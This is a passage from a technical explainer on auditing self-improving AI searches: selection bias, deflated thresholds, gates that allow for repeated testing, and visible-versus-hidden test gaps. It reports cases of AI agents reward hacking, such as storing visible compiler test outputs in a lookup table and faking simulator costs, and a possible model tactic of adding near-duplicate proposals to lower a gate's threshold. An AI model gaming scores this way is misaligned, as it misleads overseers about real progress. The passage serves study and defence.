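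### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Investors face the same problem when they test many trading strategies on past prices. They often rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Bailey and colleagues calculate that if someone tests ten worthless strategies on one year of data, the best is expected to have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.57. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a version of the ratio that corrects for this selection and for returns that are not normally distributed.

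The calculation has two steps. The first finds the Sharpe ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

SR<sub>0</sub> = √*V* [(1 − *γ*)Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Here *N* is the number of strategies tried and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, so the discarded strategies set the threshold through both their number and their spread. The second step compares the winner's ratio, SR, with this threshold:

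DSR = Φ((SR − SR<sub>0</sub>)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*<sub>3</sub>SR + (*g*<sub>4</sub> − 1)SR²/4)).

*T* is the number of returns, *g*<sub>3</sub> is their skewness (how lopsided they are), and *g*<sub>4</sub> is their kurtosis (how prone to extremes they are). In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), 545 recorded trials and a 139-day test period gave one strategy a daily Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.26, far above the ratio of any portfolio in the study.

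The same reasoning works for other scores. Suppose the best proposal in the invented log gained 0.03. Taken alone, that is three standard deviations of noise, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.9%. After subtracting the 0.027 expected from luck, only 0.3 standard deviations remain, and the level falls to 62%. (This is a confidence level, and shouldn't be read as the probability that the improvement is real.)

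*N* and *V* are hard to choose. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes both from a ledger of every distinct strategy that a search by language models tested, whereas other studies might rely on an author's estimate. The calculation leaves out strategies that the researchers planted as demonstrations, because their extreme scores would distort the variance. Extreme scores can also distort the variance in logs of code edits. If the 150 scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 because some edits did serious damage, the threshold would be 0.13, and hardly any realistic improvement could pass. The spread of the whole log includes real differences in quality, so re-run noise is a better scale for judging whether one proposal got lucky.

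*N* should be smaller when the tests are dependent. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 tests into nine clusters before deflating the result, which reduces the factor in square brackets from 3.49 to 1.52. The strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was still below the much lower threshold of 0.11.

#### A threshold inside the search

Analysts normally apply this correction after a search ends. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built it into the gate of a search in which language models invent trading strategies, and recalculated the threshold after every trial. Of 37 searches with the gate, 36 ended without certifying any strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. On later market data, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy included zero. The frequent rejections may have been correct, but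 the experiment included no planted strategy known to work, so it could not measure how often the gate rejects good ones.

If the threshold is calculated from the log, a search can lower it by adding trials with near-average scores. Adding a trial with exactly the average score reduces √*V* by a fraction of about 1/(2*N*), while the factor that depends on *N* rises by only about 1/(2*N* ln *N*). At *N* = 150, each such trial lowers the threshold by roughly 0.27%. Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average variants into recorded searches, which lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum value for *V* reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never fall prevented it.

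Weak evidence suggests that a model may respond to this incentive. When the threshold could fall, the share of near-duplicates was 65% if the model was not shown the threshold and 69% if it was. When the threshold could not fall, the share was 64%. Each figure is the median of three runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Still, a burst of similar, mediocre proposals being rejected deserves attention wherever the gate's standard depends on past trials.

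Gençay also found that about 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. The gate still used the full count by design, because near-duplicates would reduce an estimate of the independent number and make the threshold even easier to lower. Estimating the independent number after the search ends avoids that problem.

### How far choosing the best can shift the outcome

A gate favors proposals with lucky scores, but it also changes what kind of proposal survives, even when every score is exact. One measure of this change is the KL divergence between the distributions of winners and ordinary proposals.

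The calculation starts by ranking proposals. Let *u* be the share of the proposer's output that scores below a given proposal. For an ordinary proposal, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N* independent proposals, its density is *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, because the other *N* − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup> ln(*Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup>) d*u* = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

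For *N* = 150 this is about 4.0 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible outputs. Language model researchers had often treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 earns the higher reward. Choosing the best of 150 outputs gives a 1 almost every time, but the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. If no output has a probability above *δ*, the error is at most 2*N*(*N* − 1)*δ*. With 150 proposals and no output more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.05 nats.

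Real searches often break these conditions. When a proposer keeps proposing the same few edits, as the models picking from a catalogue of 40 did, the true divergence may be far below 4.0. Noise in the scores also lowers it. If the scores were pure noise, the winner would be a random proposal and selection would not change the content.

A sequence of selections can have a larger effect than the formula suggests. Suppose a search generates 150 proposals in three rounds of 50, building each round on the previous winner. Each round can contribute up to 2.9 nats, for a total of 8.8, relative to a search that picks a random proposal in every round. When the proposer learns, the distribution of ordinary proposals also changes, so a figure based only on *N* measures the gate's part of the optimization pressure but not the proposer's. Saving samples from the original proposer, or the means to produce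 them, provides a fixed baseline for comparing later proposals.

### Which features the gate favours

The *selection differential*, a measure from biology, is easier to interpret because it applies to one trait at a time. *Selection on multiple characters* defines it as a trait's mean after selection minus its mean before. For a search, it is the mean among accepted proposals minus the mean among all proposals, so calculating it requires data on the rejected ones. If accepted edits in the invented log add 40 lines of code on average and all edits add 25, the differential is 15 lines.

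The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 accepted edits. If the number of added lines has a standard deviation of 20, the mean of 12 edits has a standard error of about 5.8, so a differential of 15 is probably more than chance, but its size is uncertain. The size is even less certain if several of the 12 edits are variations on one idea.

The differential can also be split into a sum of differentials, one for each of the gate's checks. Suppose all 200 edits add 25 lines on average, and the 150 that ran add 20. Crashing then selected against long edits, with a differential of −5, and the later checks selected for them, with a differential of +20. The total of +15 doesn't show these opposing effects. The later figure is usually more useful for monitoring, since long edits may crash more often just because they contain more mistakes.

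#### Direct and correlated selection

A gate may accept long edits more often only because of something else that long edits tend to contain. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, addressed the same problem in living things by using regression on several traits at once. To apply their method to a search, an analyst assigns each accepted proposal a value of 1 divided by the acceptance rate and each rejected proposal a value of 0, then regresses these values on all the measured traits together. Each coefficient, called a selection gradient, estimates the direct selection on one trait with the others held constant.

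Suppose the analyst also counts error handlers, pieces of code that catch an error so that the program can continue. Measured in standard deviations, the differential is 15/20 = 0.75 for lines added and, say, 1.25 for error handlers, and the correlation between the two traits is 0.6. The gradients *β*<sub>1</sub> for lines and *β*<sub>2</sub> for handlers must then satisfy

0.75 = *β*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*β*<sub>2</sub>

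1.25 = 0.6*β*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>.

The solution is *β*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *β*<sub>2</sub> = 1.25. The gate selects for error handlers, and the extra lines merely come with them. This matters because some handlers make a program more robust, while others only hide its failures from the test.

The same pattern occurs in plants. *Life history traits and phenotypic selection among sunflower crop–wild hybrids* found that seedlings were more likely to survive to flowering if they emerged early, grew tall or had long leaves, but only leaf length had a significant effect in a regression that included all three traits.

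Regression cannot account for a trait that nobody measured. If handlers tend to appear in edits that also skip slow test cases, and the analyst counted only the handlers, the regression will attribute the effect of skipping tests to the handlers. Twelve accepted proposals are also too few to separate the effects of more than a couple of traits.

A proposer that learns can also bias the estimate, because the mix of proposals changes during the search. Early edits might be short and often accepted, while later ones are long and rarely accepted because the incumbent has improved. Pooling the whole log would then make the gate appear to favour short edits, even if length made no difference at any point. The study *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon* avoided a similar error by comparing each fish with others of its own sex and season. A monitor can likewise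 compare proposals within groups tested against the same incumbent and the same version of the checks, then average the results across groups.

### Gates that allow for repeated testing

The methods described so far correct for selection after it has happened. A gate can also limit the harm from selection in advance, by restricting the information the proposer gets from each rejection or by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

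#### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions usually show entrants a public score on hidden labels, and entrants can learn about those labels by submitting many times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack in which the entrant submits random answers, keeps those that score better than chance and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission matches slightly more than half of the labels by luck, so the vote tends to match more of them than a single submission does.

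A rough calculation for 4,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions puts the best single submission about 2.6 percentage points above chance and the majority vote about 11 points above. The expected maximum accounts only for the best single submission's score. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 labels. The score on an ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, and the same answers did no better than chance on 8,000 other labels.

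Their defence, called the Ladder, works as follows:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a margin *η*, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of *η*.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

An entrant whose submission is rejected therefore learns only that it was not a clear improvement. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin *η* is 0.01, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of different feedback histories an entrant could see, and so the number of submissions that could follow from them. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup> for *k* submissions and *n* labels. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error proportional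 to √(*k*/*n*).

The proof allows each submission to depend on all the earlier feedback, so it covers a proposer that learns. Its guarantee weakens when a proposer gets feedback from several separate sources. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A team of agents could create the same problem if each agent had its own incumbent and the agents shared what they learned.

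When a proposal is rejected, the Ladder shows the proposer only the last published best score, whereas systems such as SkillOpt report how far the rejected edit lowered the score. Detailed feedback can help a search improve faster, but it also gives the proposer more information about the test. A system that withholds the exact score from the proposer can still record it in a private log for auditors.

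#### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The designers set an error budget, *δ*, which is the highest acceptable probability that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. Each candidate that reaches the final test uses up part of this budget, whether or not it passes.

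One way to divide the budget is to allow attempt *k* an error probability of *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These probabilities sum to at most *δ*, however long the search runs. With *δ* = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the second 0.83%. If all 42 visible winners in the invented log went to a final test, the last would get 0.0028%.

This guarantee holds even if candidates depend on each other and on every earlier result. The main condition is that each test remains valid after the proposer has chosen its candidate, so in practice the system fixes the candidate first and then draws new test cases. The proposer also must not be able to alter the evaluator or the record of spending, and a restart must not reset the count.

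This protection can require many test cases. Under a general formula from Wu and colleagues, about 51,000 cases are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 at the first attempt, and about 102,000 are enough at the 42nd. More specialized tests may need fewer.

Their experiments show mixed benefits. In 2,000 simulated searches for settings of a numerical method, a gate that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of searches. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none but needed about nine times as much testing. A gate that tested each candidate at the usual 5% level also accepted none, with less testing than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In a second set of simulations, the error budget reduced the share of searches with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all of this reduction came from rejecting changes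 that had no effect, and the final results were worse because the strict gate also rejected real improvements.

A rejection by such a gate late in a search is weak evidence that the proposal was bad. In the second set of simulations, the test had a 28.7% chance of detecting a moderate gain at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level allowed for the tenth attempt. The log should therefore record the error level of each test. The acceptance rate may also fall because the error budget is shrinking, even if the proposer has not changed.

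The guarantee also covers only the score that the designers chose, on the kind of cases they tested. An agent that edits itself can change the conditions under which it later works. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects for this in a similar gate, but its statistical components have been proved valid only separately. They have not yet been proved safe together when the agent proposes its own edits and may exploit any weakness in the tests.

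## Proposals that win on the visible score and fail the hidden one

A gate with a hidden test rejects some proposals that the visible score alone would have let through. These rejections are the most direct evidence a log can contain of pressure on the measurement. Unlike a crash or a low score, which shows only that a proposal was poor, a visible win followed by a hidden failure shows that the search raised the score without a matching gain in what the score stands for. Without the hidden test, the proposal would have become the incumbent, and later proposals would have built on it.

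An investigator can tell that a proposal won on the visible score and failed the hidden one without guessing at the proposer's intentions. But they can't determine the cause from the log entry alone, because luck, overfitting to the visible tests and a flaw in the scorer can all produce the same entry.

### Choosing a denominator

In the invented log, 30 of the 42 rule-abiding visible winners failed the hidden test, a visible-hidden failure rate of 71%. An analyst could also divide the same 30 by other totals:

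| Denominator | Proposals | Share that won visibly and failed the hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-abiding visible winners | 42 | 71% |
| Rejected proposals with a score | 138 | 22% |
| All rejected proposals | 188 | 16% |
| All proposals | 200 | 15% |

The 71% figure is usually the most useful because it measures how often a visible win is misleading. The other shares also depend on unrelated problems. If the 50 crashed proposals had run and merely scored low, the share among scored rejections would drop from 22% to 16%, even though the visible score would be no more reliable.

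With only 42 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 56% to 83%. This interval assumes the proposals are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if many of them are variations on one idea.

The rate also lacks a baseline, because the gate never ran the 90 visible losers on the hidden tests. Running a random sample of them on those tests would supply one. A visible win would still be a useful sign of quality if 95% of the losers failed, but it would be no sign of quality if 71% did.

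### The rejected rewrites of AIDE²

AIDE² is a real case in which rejected proposals received both scores. An outer agent rewrites an inner research agent, which gets a fixed dollar budget for each task and returns one solution. The tasks cover machine learning, heuristics for hard optimization problems and the code that surrounds language models. The system averages the solutions' held-out scores over all tasks and several runs. The gate keeps a rewrite only if its average is higher than the incumbent's, with no margin for noise.

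In the main eight-day run, Srikanth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite the agent and Gemini 3 Flash to run each resulting version. Seven of the 99 rewrites were accepted, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The final grade was 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco AI's own engineers had developed over two years.

About a quarter of the graded rejections from three runs had beaten the incumbent on the visible score. Like the 22% in the table, this is a share of scored rejections, not the failure rate among visible winners. The researchers don't give the counts needed to calculate that rate, but it can be roughly estimated. If each run had 99 rewrites, the 13 acceptances leave 284 rejections. If between half and all of those were graded, and every accepted rewrite also won on the visible score, then 73% to 85% of visible winners failed the hidden one.

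The AIDE² figure is no evidence that the rewrites exploited the visible score, because chance could produce an even higher rate. Suppose all 100 agents in a run were equally good, with unrelated noise in their two scores. A new agent would beat the incumbent's visible score about half the time but would seldom beat the incumbent's hidden score, which is the best so far. About 96% of visible winners would then fail on the hidden score.

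Tournaments judged by a language model clearly lowered the grade, by 0.090, but the changes from several other rejected rewrites were within noise. Some of these rewrites were safeguards against misleading scores. One treated frequent returns to the same solution as a sign of overfitting, and another group preferred a more robust solution when the top scores were nearly tied, so the gate may have discarded useful protection. It did accept a rule meant to penalize lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed that rule on later runs, they found it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

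Weco AI both built AIDE² and evaluated it, so the results call for replication by someone else.

### Whether more search widens the gap

AIDE² also produced agents that hacked less on GPU kernel tasks, which were not used to select agents. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 pairs of kernel and training program) to 32% (12 of 38). Srikanth and colleagues measured a rate of 39% for both the incumbent at step 47 and the human-engineered agent. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is small and some pairs may share a kernel. The cause is unknown, but one possible cause is a line in the final agent's prompts that reminds the model of the private test and asks for robust solutions.

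Two other studies from the company point the other way. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, followed coding agents over long searches. On GPU kernels, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking. According to the full text, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint in *SpecBench*, they are the share of tasks with a faster kernel in isolation minus the share with faster training. This difference is a lower bound on the hacking rate, because each task that improves only in training cancels out one that improves only in isolation.

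In the workshop study, 73.8% of all kernel runs improved the isolated speed without improving the training speed. This percentage includes runs that never improved the isolated speed in its denominator, so the failure rate among runs that did improve it must be at least as high. But some of these kernels were probably legitimate speedups, because a kernel that accounts for little of the training time can be much faster and still barely change the total.

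*SpecBench* asks agents to build 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a written specification and tests of single features. The hidden tests combine those features but add no requirements beyond the specification. The typical gap between the two pass rates stayed above zero throughout the search, and the gap's 90th percentile often grew. That percentile also rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the fit was weak (*R*² = 0.21).

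The clearest case involved a C compiler. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, an agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search chose the lookup table because it selected on the visible score alone. If acceptance had also depended on a hidden test, the table would have been rejected, and the rejection log would have shown its high visible score alongside its hidden failure.

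*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimization, which helps when the hidden tests are simply harder than the visible ones. The real version of the compiler had a gap of 10 points and the table had a gap of 97, so switching to the table widened the gap by 87 points.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, features worked alone but not together, which is why one SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores, which suggests unfinished work more than deliberate exploitation. Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

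The decline in AIDE² is compatible with the widening in the other two studies, whose searches kept whatever raised the visible score. AIDE² selected its agents on held-out results, which favours agents whose solutions still work on new data. The studies also searched to different depths. Each AIDE² agent had only 20 steps per kernel, so its 32% can't be used to predict what would happen after 100 steps.

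Evidence from outside Weco AI also suggests that selection can spread an exploit. In one search described in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the top 69 distinct programs for scheduling transactions all used the same exploit. In *Infinity Machine*, 39 of 104 runs beat their parent's visible score, and in eight of those (21%) the gain came wholly or partly from a faulty scorer.

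### Totals that hide subgroup failures

A proposal can pass both the visible and the hidden score and still do damage, because both are usually averages. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn, so lowering the predictions everywhere could raise the overall score.

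| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal forest score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive version | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler version | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The overall difference of 0.0007 was within the noise, but the aggressive version made predictions much worse for forests that do burn. A separate monitoring program, which used a language model as a judge, rejected the aggressive version because of its regional results and accepted the gentler one. The problem occurred in a single clean run, which is too little evidence to estimate how common it is.

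The 12 accepted proposals in the invented log could include failures of this kind, which the 71% figure would not include. An auditor can look for them later if the hidden result is stored for every test case, not just the total. *SAGE* (2026) uses item-level results in the gate itself, comparing the proposal with the incumbent on each item and giving extra weight to items that got worse. This lowered the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 settings compared with a gate that used only the total.

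Looking at more subgroups also produces more false alarms. With ten independent groups and a 5% error rate for each, a harmless proposal has a 40% chance of failing at least one. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) describes related problems with a popular measure, the score of the worst-performing group. Choosing the best of many prompts can create an apparent gain by chance, and the measure can also hide a real gain. One prompt raised accuracy at detecting toxic text by 0.061 in Amharic, initially the weakest language. But German slipped slightly and became the weakest, so the worst-group score rose by only 0.024. Choosing the groups before the search begins avoids much of this confusion.

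### Separating chance, overfitting and exploits

The broad definition of reward hacking can include overfitting, so it helps to separate out *exploits*, proposals that take advantage of a flaw in the scorer. Three checks give different results for each cause:

| Check | Lucky score | Overfitting | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run on the same visible tests | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | Gain remains |
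| New test cases, same scorer | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Gain usually remains |
| Repaired or independent scorer | Gain shrinks | Gain may remain on the old cases | Gain disappears |

The easiest first check is to re-run the winning proposal and average the new scores, leaving out the score that made it win, since selection favours lucky scores. Apparent overfitting often turns out to be noise. *AIRA2* (2026) attributes the overfitting reported in earlier studies of research agents to noisy evaluation rather than memorized data.

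A proposal may also fail the hidden score by chance. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a strict gate allowed no net loss on any requirement. In three runs, the researchers entered the unchanged starting prompt as a new candidate, and it failed by one or two test items. Small hidden sets are especially unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that with four to eight hidden cases, a single case is worth 12 to 25 percentage points.

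A monitor can measure the effect of chance the same way, by resubmitting the incumbent many times under new names and counting what fraction of the copies that win on the visible score then fail the hidden one. If 60% of the winning copies failed, a failure rate of 71% among 42 real proposals would be unremarkable.

If a proposal's visible gain survives re-runs but shrinks on new cases of the same kind, the proposal has overfit to the cases it was tuned on. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes another check, in which a fresh agent receives a very short description of a successful strategy and the training data, but no access to the validation set that guided the original search. Gains that came from exploiting the validation set disappeared, so the check caught every exploiting result, though it also wrongly flagged 9% of honest ones. The researchers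 had induced the exploitation by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximize the score at all costs, so subtler cases might be harder to catch.

Neither re-runs nor new cases will expose every exploit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* describes a simulator that calculated the cost of moving data between clouds. It took its prices from data that the candidate program submitted, so a program could make its cost appear to be a fraction of the true figure. Re-running the program reproduced the false cost every time, and only a comparison with the real network revealed it. If the hidden test shares such a flaw, the proposal passes both tests and is not counted as a failure, so the failure rate can miss the most effective exploits.

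Reading the edit can catch some of these proposals. In *Infinity Machine*, an agent had to build the smallest possible network that adds numbers. It cut the official parameter count to one by moving four weights into the code as constants, then disclosed the loophole in its final message. In two of the four gaming incidents, agents described the exploit in their reports before the operator found it in the scores. The proposer's notes are therefore worth reading, although an agent may also exploit a flaw without mentioning it. Exploits can also be visible in the code. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), several evolved agents contained the crash patterns of the tasks used in the search.

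Review is less dependable when the model that made the proposals does it. In the workshop study that Zhao and colleagues reprint, asking the agent to check for reward hacking after each improvement in the visible score lowered the rate of reward hacking on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same check.

An investigator can also test a suspicion about an edit experimentally. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark in which evolved instructions had improved the score by more than three percentage points. Adding one sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. That sentence described a behavior that the evaluation rewarded across most of a benchmark's tasks. After the researchers repaired the evaluations, new searches did not reproduce the gain. To test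 a rejected proposal in the same way, an investigator can apply only the suspicious part to the incumbent, check whether the visible gain returns, and then fix the scorer and test again.

### How a hidden test wears out

A hidden test is reliable at first because the proposals don't depend on its contents. Each time the proposer is told whether a proposal passed, this independence weakens, because later proposals build on the ones that passed. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this loss of independence from the problems of picking the luckiest of several candidates and running many tests, which remain even when every test uses new data.

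They show how to reuse one test set safely if the proposer learns only which proposals pass. Suppose each round tests *K* candidates, and *p* rounds out of the previous *t* − 1 ended in an acceptance. There are C(*t* − 1, *p*)*K*<sup>*p*</sup> possible histories of this kind, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* rounds. Each history could have led the proposer to different candidates, so the error budget *α* has to cover them all. The method gives each comparison an error level of

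*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) C(*t* − 1, *p*)*K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>].

For pass-or-fail tasks, the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect is about √(2*d* ln(2/*δ*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results.

Suppose the 42 visible winners in the invented log were tested one at a time on a hidden set of 10,000 tasks, with *α* = 5% and *d* = 5%. The first test could detect a gain of about 0.7 percentage points. By the 42nd, after 11 acceptances, there would be about 3.2 billion possible histories, and the smallest gain detectable on the same tasks would be 2.0 points.

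In experiments with a model that classifies forest cover, up to 20.7% of the changes that other gates accepted were not real improvements. Sun and colleagues' method accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

More detailed feedback makes a hidden test unreliable sooner. *VERSE* (2026) returns hidden losses and summaries of outcomes to its optimizer, and notes that the possible bias grows with how much information this feedback reveals. The grades that AIDE² shows its outer agent are feedback of this kind.

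In practice, repeated use can degrade a test set much more slowly than in the worst case. On eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores, with little sign of overfitting. A likely reason is that good machine learning strategies are short and fairly standard, so they contain little information about a particular test set. A search for loopholes may not have that protection.

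The safest approach is to stop reusing the data. The Statistical Gödel Machine and the method in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) both freeze each candidate before collecting a new sample to test it. This requires more data, but the proposer cannot have adapted to a sample that did not yet exist.

As the proposer learns what the hidden test accepts, fewer of the proposals that win on the visible score will fail it, even if the proposals are no better. A third set of tests can reveal this, provided that its results never reach the search. If the failure rate falls on the hidden test but not on the third set, the hidden test is probably no longer a reliable measure of improvement.

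## Measuring what a constraint costs the search

In the invented log, the gate scored 18 proposals before rejecting them for breaking a rule, so the log shows what the search would gain without the rule. The size of that gain matters because a proposer that learns from scores is more likely to make proposals that break a rule if the rule blocks large gains.

### The constraint premium

The *constraint premium* is the extra score that proposals gain by breaking a rule. The simplest estimate, the raw premium, is the mean score of rule-breaking proposals minus the mean score of compliant ones. The 18 refused proposals average 0.02 above the incumbent on the visible score, and the 132 compliant proposals with a score average 0.01 below it. The raw premium is therefore

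0.02 − (−0.01) = 0.03.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.05√(1/18 + 1/132), or about 0.013, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.005 to 0.055. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of refusals, so scoring more compliant proposals would barely narrow the interval.

The mean can also hide a single powerful exploit. The refused proposals would still average 0.02 above the incumbent if 17 of them scored 0.01 below it and one scored 0.53 above it. An analyst should also report the highest score in each group and the share of each group that beat the incumbent.

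It also helps to calculate how much breaking the rule changes the hidden score. If breaking the rule raises only the visible score, the gain probably comes from a flaw in the visible scorer. If it raises both scores, the rule may be blocking real improvements, or the two scorers may share a flaw.

A high premium is not evidence of intent. Larger models often score better, so a random sampler that sometimes exceeded a memory limit could show a high premium without learning anything about the limit.

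### Comparing similar proposals

The raw premium can be misleading if the kinds of proposal that break a rule would have scored well anyway. Suppose the invented log contains two kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Refused proposals | Mean vs incumbent | Compliant proposals | Mean vs incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to speed | 15 | +0.03 | 44 | +0.03 |
| Changes to instructions | 3 | −0.03 | 88 | −0.03 |
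| All | 18 | +0.02 | 132 | −0.01 |

Within each kind of edit, breaking the rule gains nothing. The raw premium of 0.03 appears only because most of the refused edits are changes to speed, which tend to score well. To correct for this, an analyst can calculate the premium for each kind and average the results, weighting each by its number of refused proposals. This method fails for any kind of edit that always breaks the rule, because there are no compliant proposals to compare with.

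Timing can cause the same problem if most of the rule-breaking proposals came early, when the incumbent was weak. As with selection differentials, comparing only proposals that faced the same incumbent removes this effect. But the invented log has 13 incumbents and only 18 refusals, so many of the comparisons would rest on one or two proposals.

An analyst can measure a constraint's effect more cleanly by removing the part of a rejected proposal that breaks the rule, leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring both versions. The difference is how much breaking the rule added to that proposal's score. Some proposals don't work without the forbidden part, and for those the experiment shows only that they depend on it.

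### Proposals refused before scoring

Many gates check rules first, because a rule check often uses fewer resources and is safer than a full test. The refused proposals then have no scores, so the premium is unknown rather than zero. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the incumbent has 0.70, the average of the missing scores could be anywhere from 0.70 below the incumbent to 0.30 above it.

Investigators can sometimes score rejected proposals afterwards in isolation, on copied data, with no network access or real credentials. This is reasonable when scoring them cannot cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, as with a limit on file size or a ban on editing tests, but not when running the proposal is dangerous. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) advises excluding unsafe temperatures before the search chooses an experiment. Nobody should run an unsafe experiment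 just to measure how the constraint affects the search.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested refused changes offline. On a customer-service benchmark, their system had to undo some changes to an agent without a saved copy of the old version, so it generated new edits to reverse them. The gate refused all three edits. When Wang and Qi ran them on the benchmark's 30 training tasks, the share of tasks that returned to their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than for an unchanged agent, so the refusals had prevented incomplete repairs.

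A brief live trial is a poor substitute for isolation because reverting a change does not undo its effects on tasks. In the same study, accepted changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were deployed.

The proposer should not see scores from isolated tests, because it could learn from them which rules raise its score the most when broken. The rule check also needs testing. On their own platform, Wang and Qi found that a language model meant to penalize unbalanced training data gave the same score, 0.250, in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. A premium based on such a check would be the difference between two arbitrary groups. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property that a check is supposed to measure and seeing whether the result changes.

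### The Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning often penalizes violations instead of refusing proposals, so there are no refused proposals to compare with accepted ones. But some training methods adjust the size of the penalty automatically, and its size gives information about how much the constraint reduces reward.

Let *J* be a policy's expected reward and *C* its expected cost, such as the share of its outputs that break a rule. Let *V*(*d*) be the highest reward that any policy can reach while keeping *C* at or below a limit *d*. A Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty and maximizes

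*J* − *λ*(*C* − *d*),

where *λ* ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Suppose that for some value *λ*\*, the maximum of this expression equals *V*(*d*). Then every policy satisfies

*J* − *λ*\*(*C* − *d*) ≤ *V*(*d*).

The best policy under a slightly looser limit, *d* + *ε*, has reward *V*(*d* + *ε*) and a cost of at most *d* + *ε*. Substituting these values gives *V*(*d* + *ε*) ≤ *V*(*d*) + *λ*\**ε*. The same step with a tighter limit, *d* − *ε*, gives *V*(*d* − *ε*) ≤ *V*(*d*) − *λ*\**ε*. Together,

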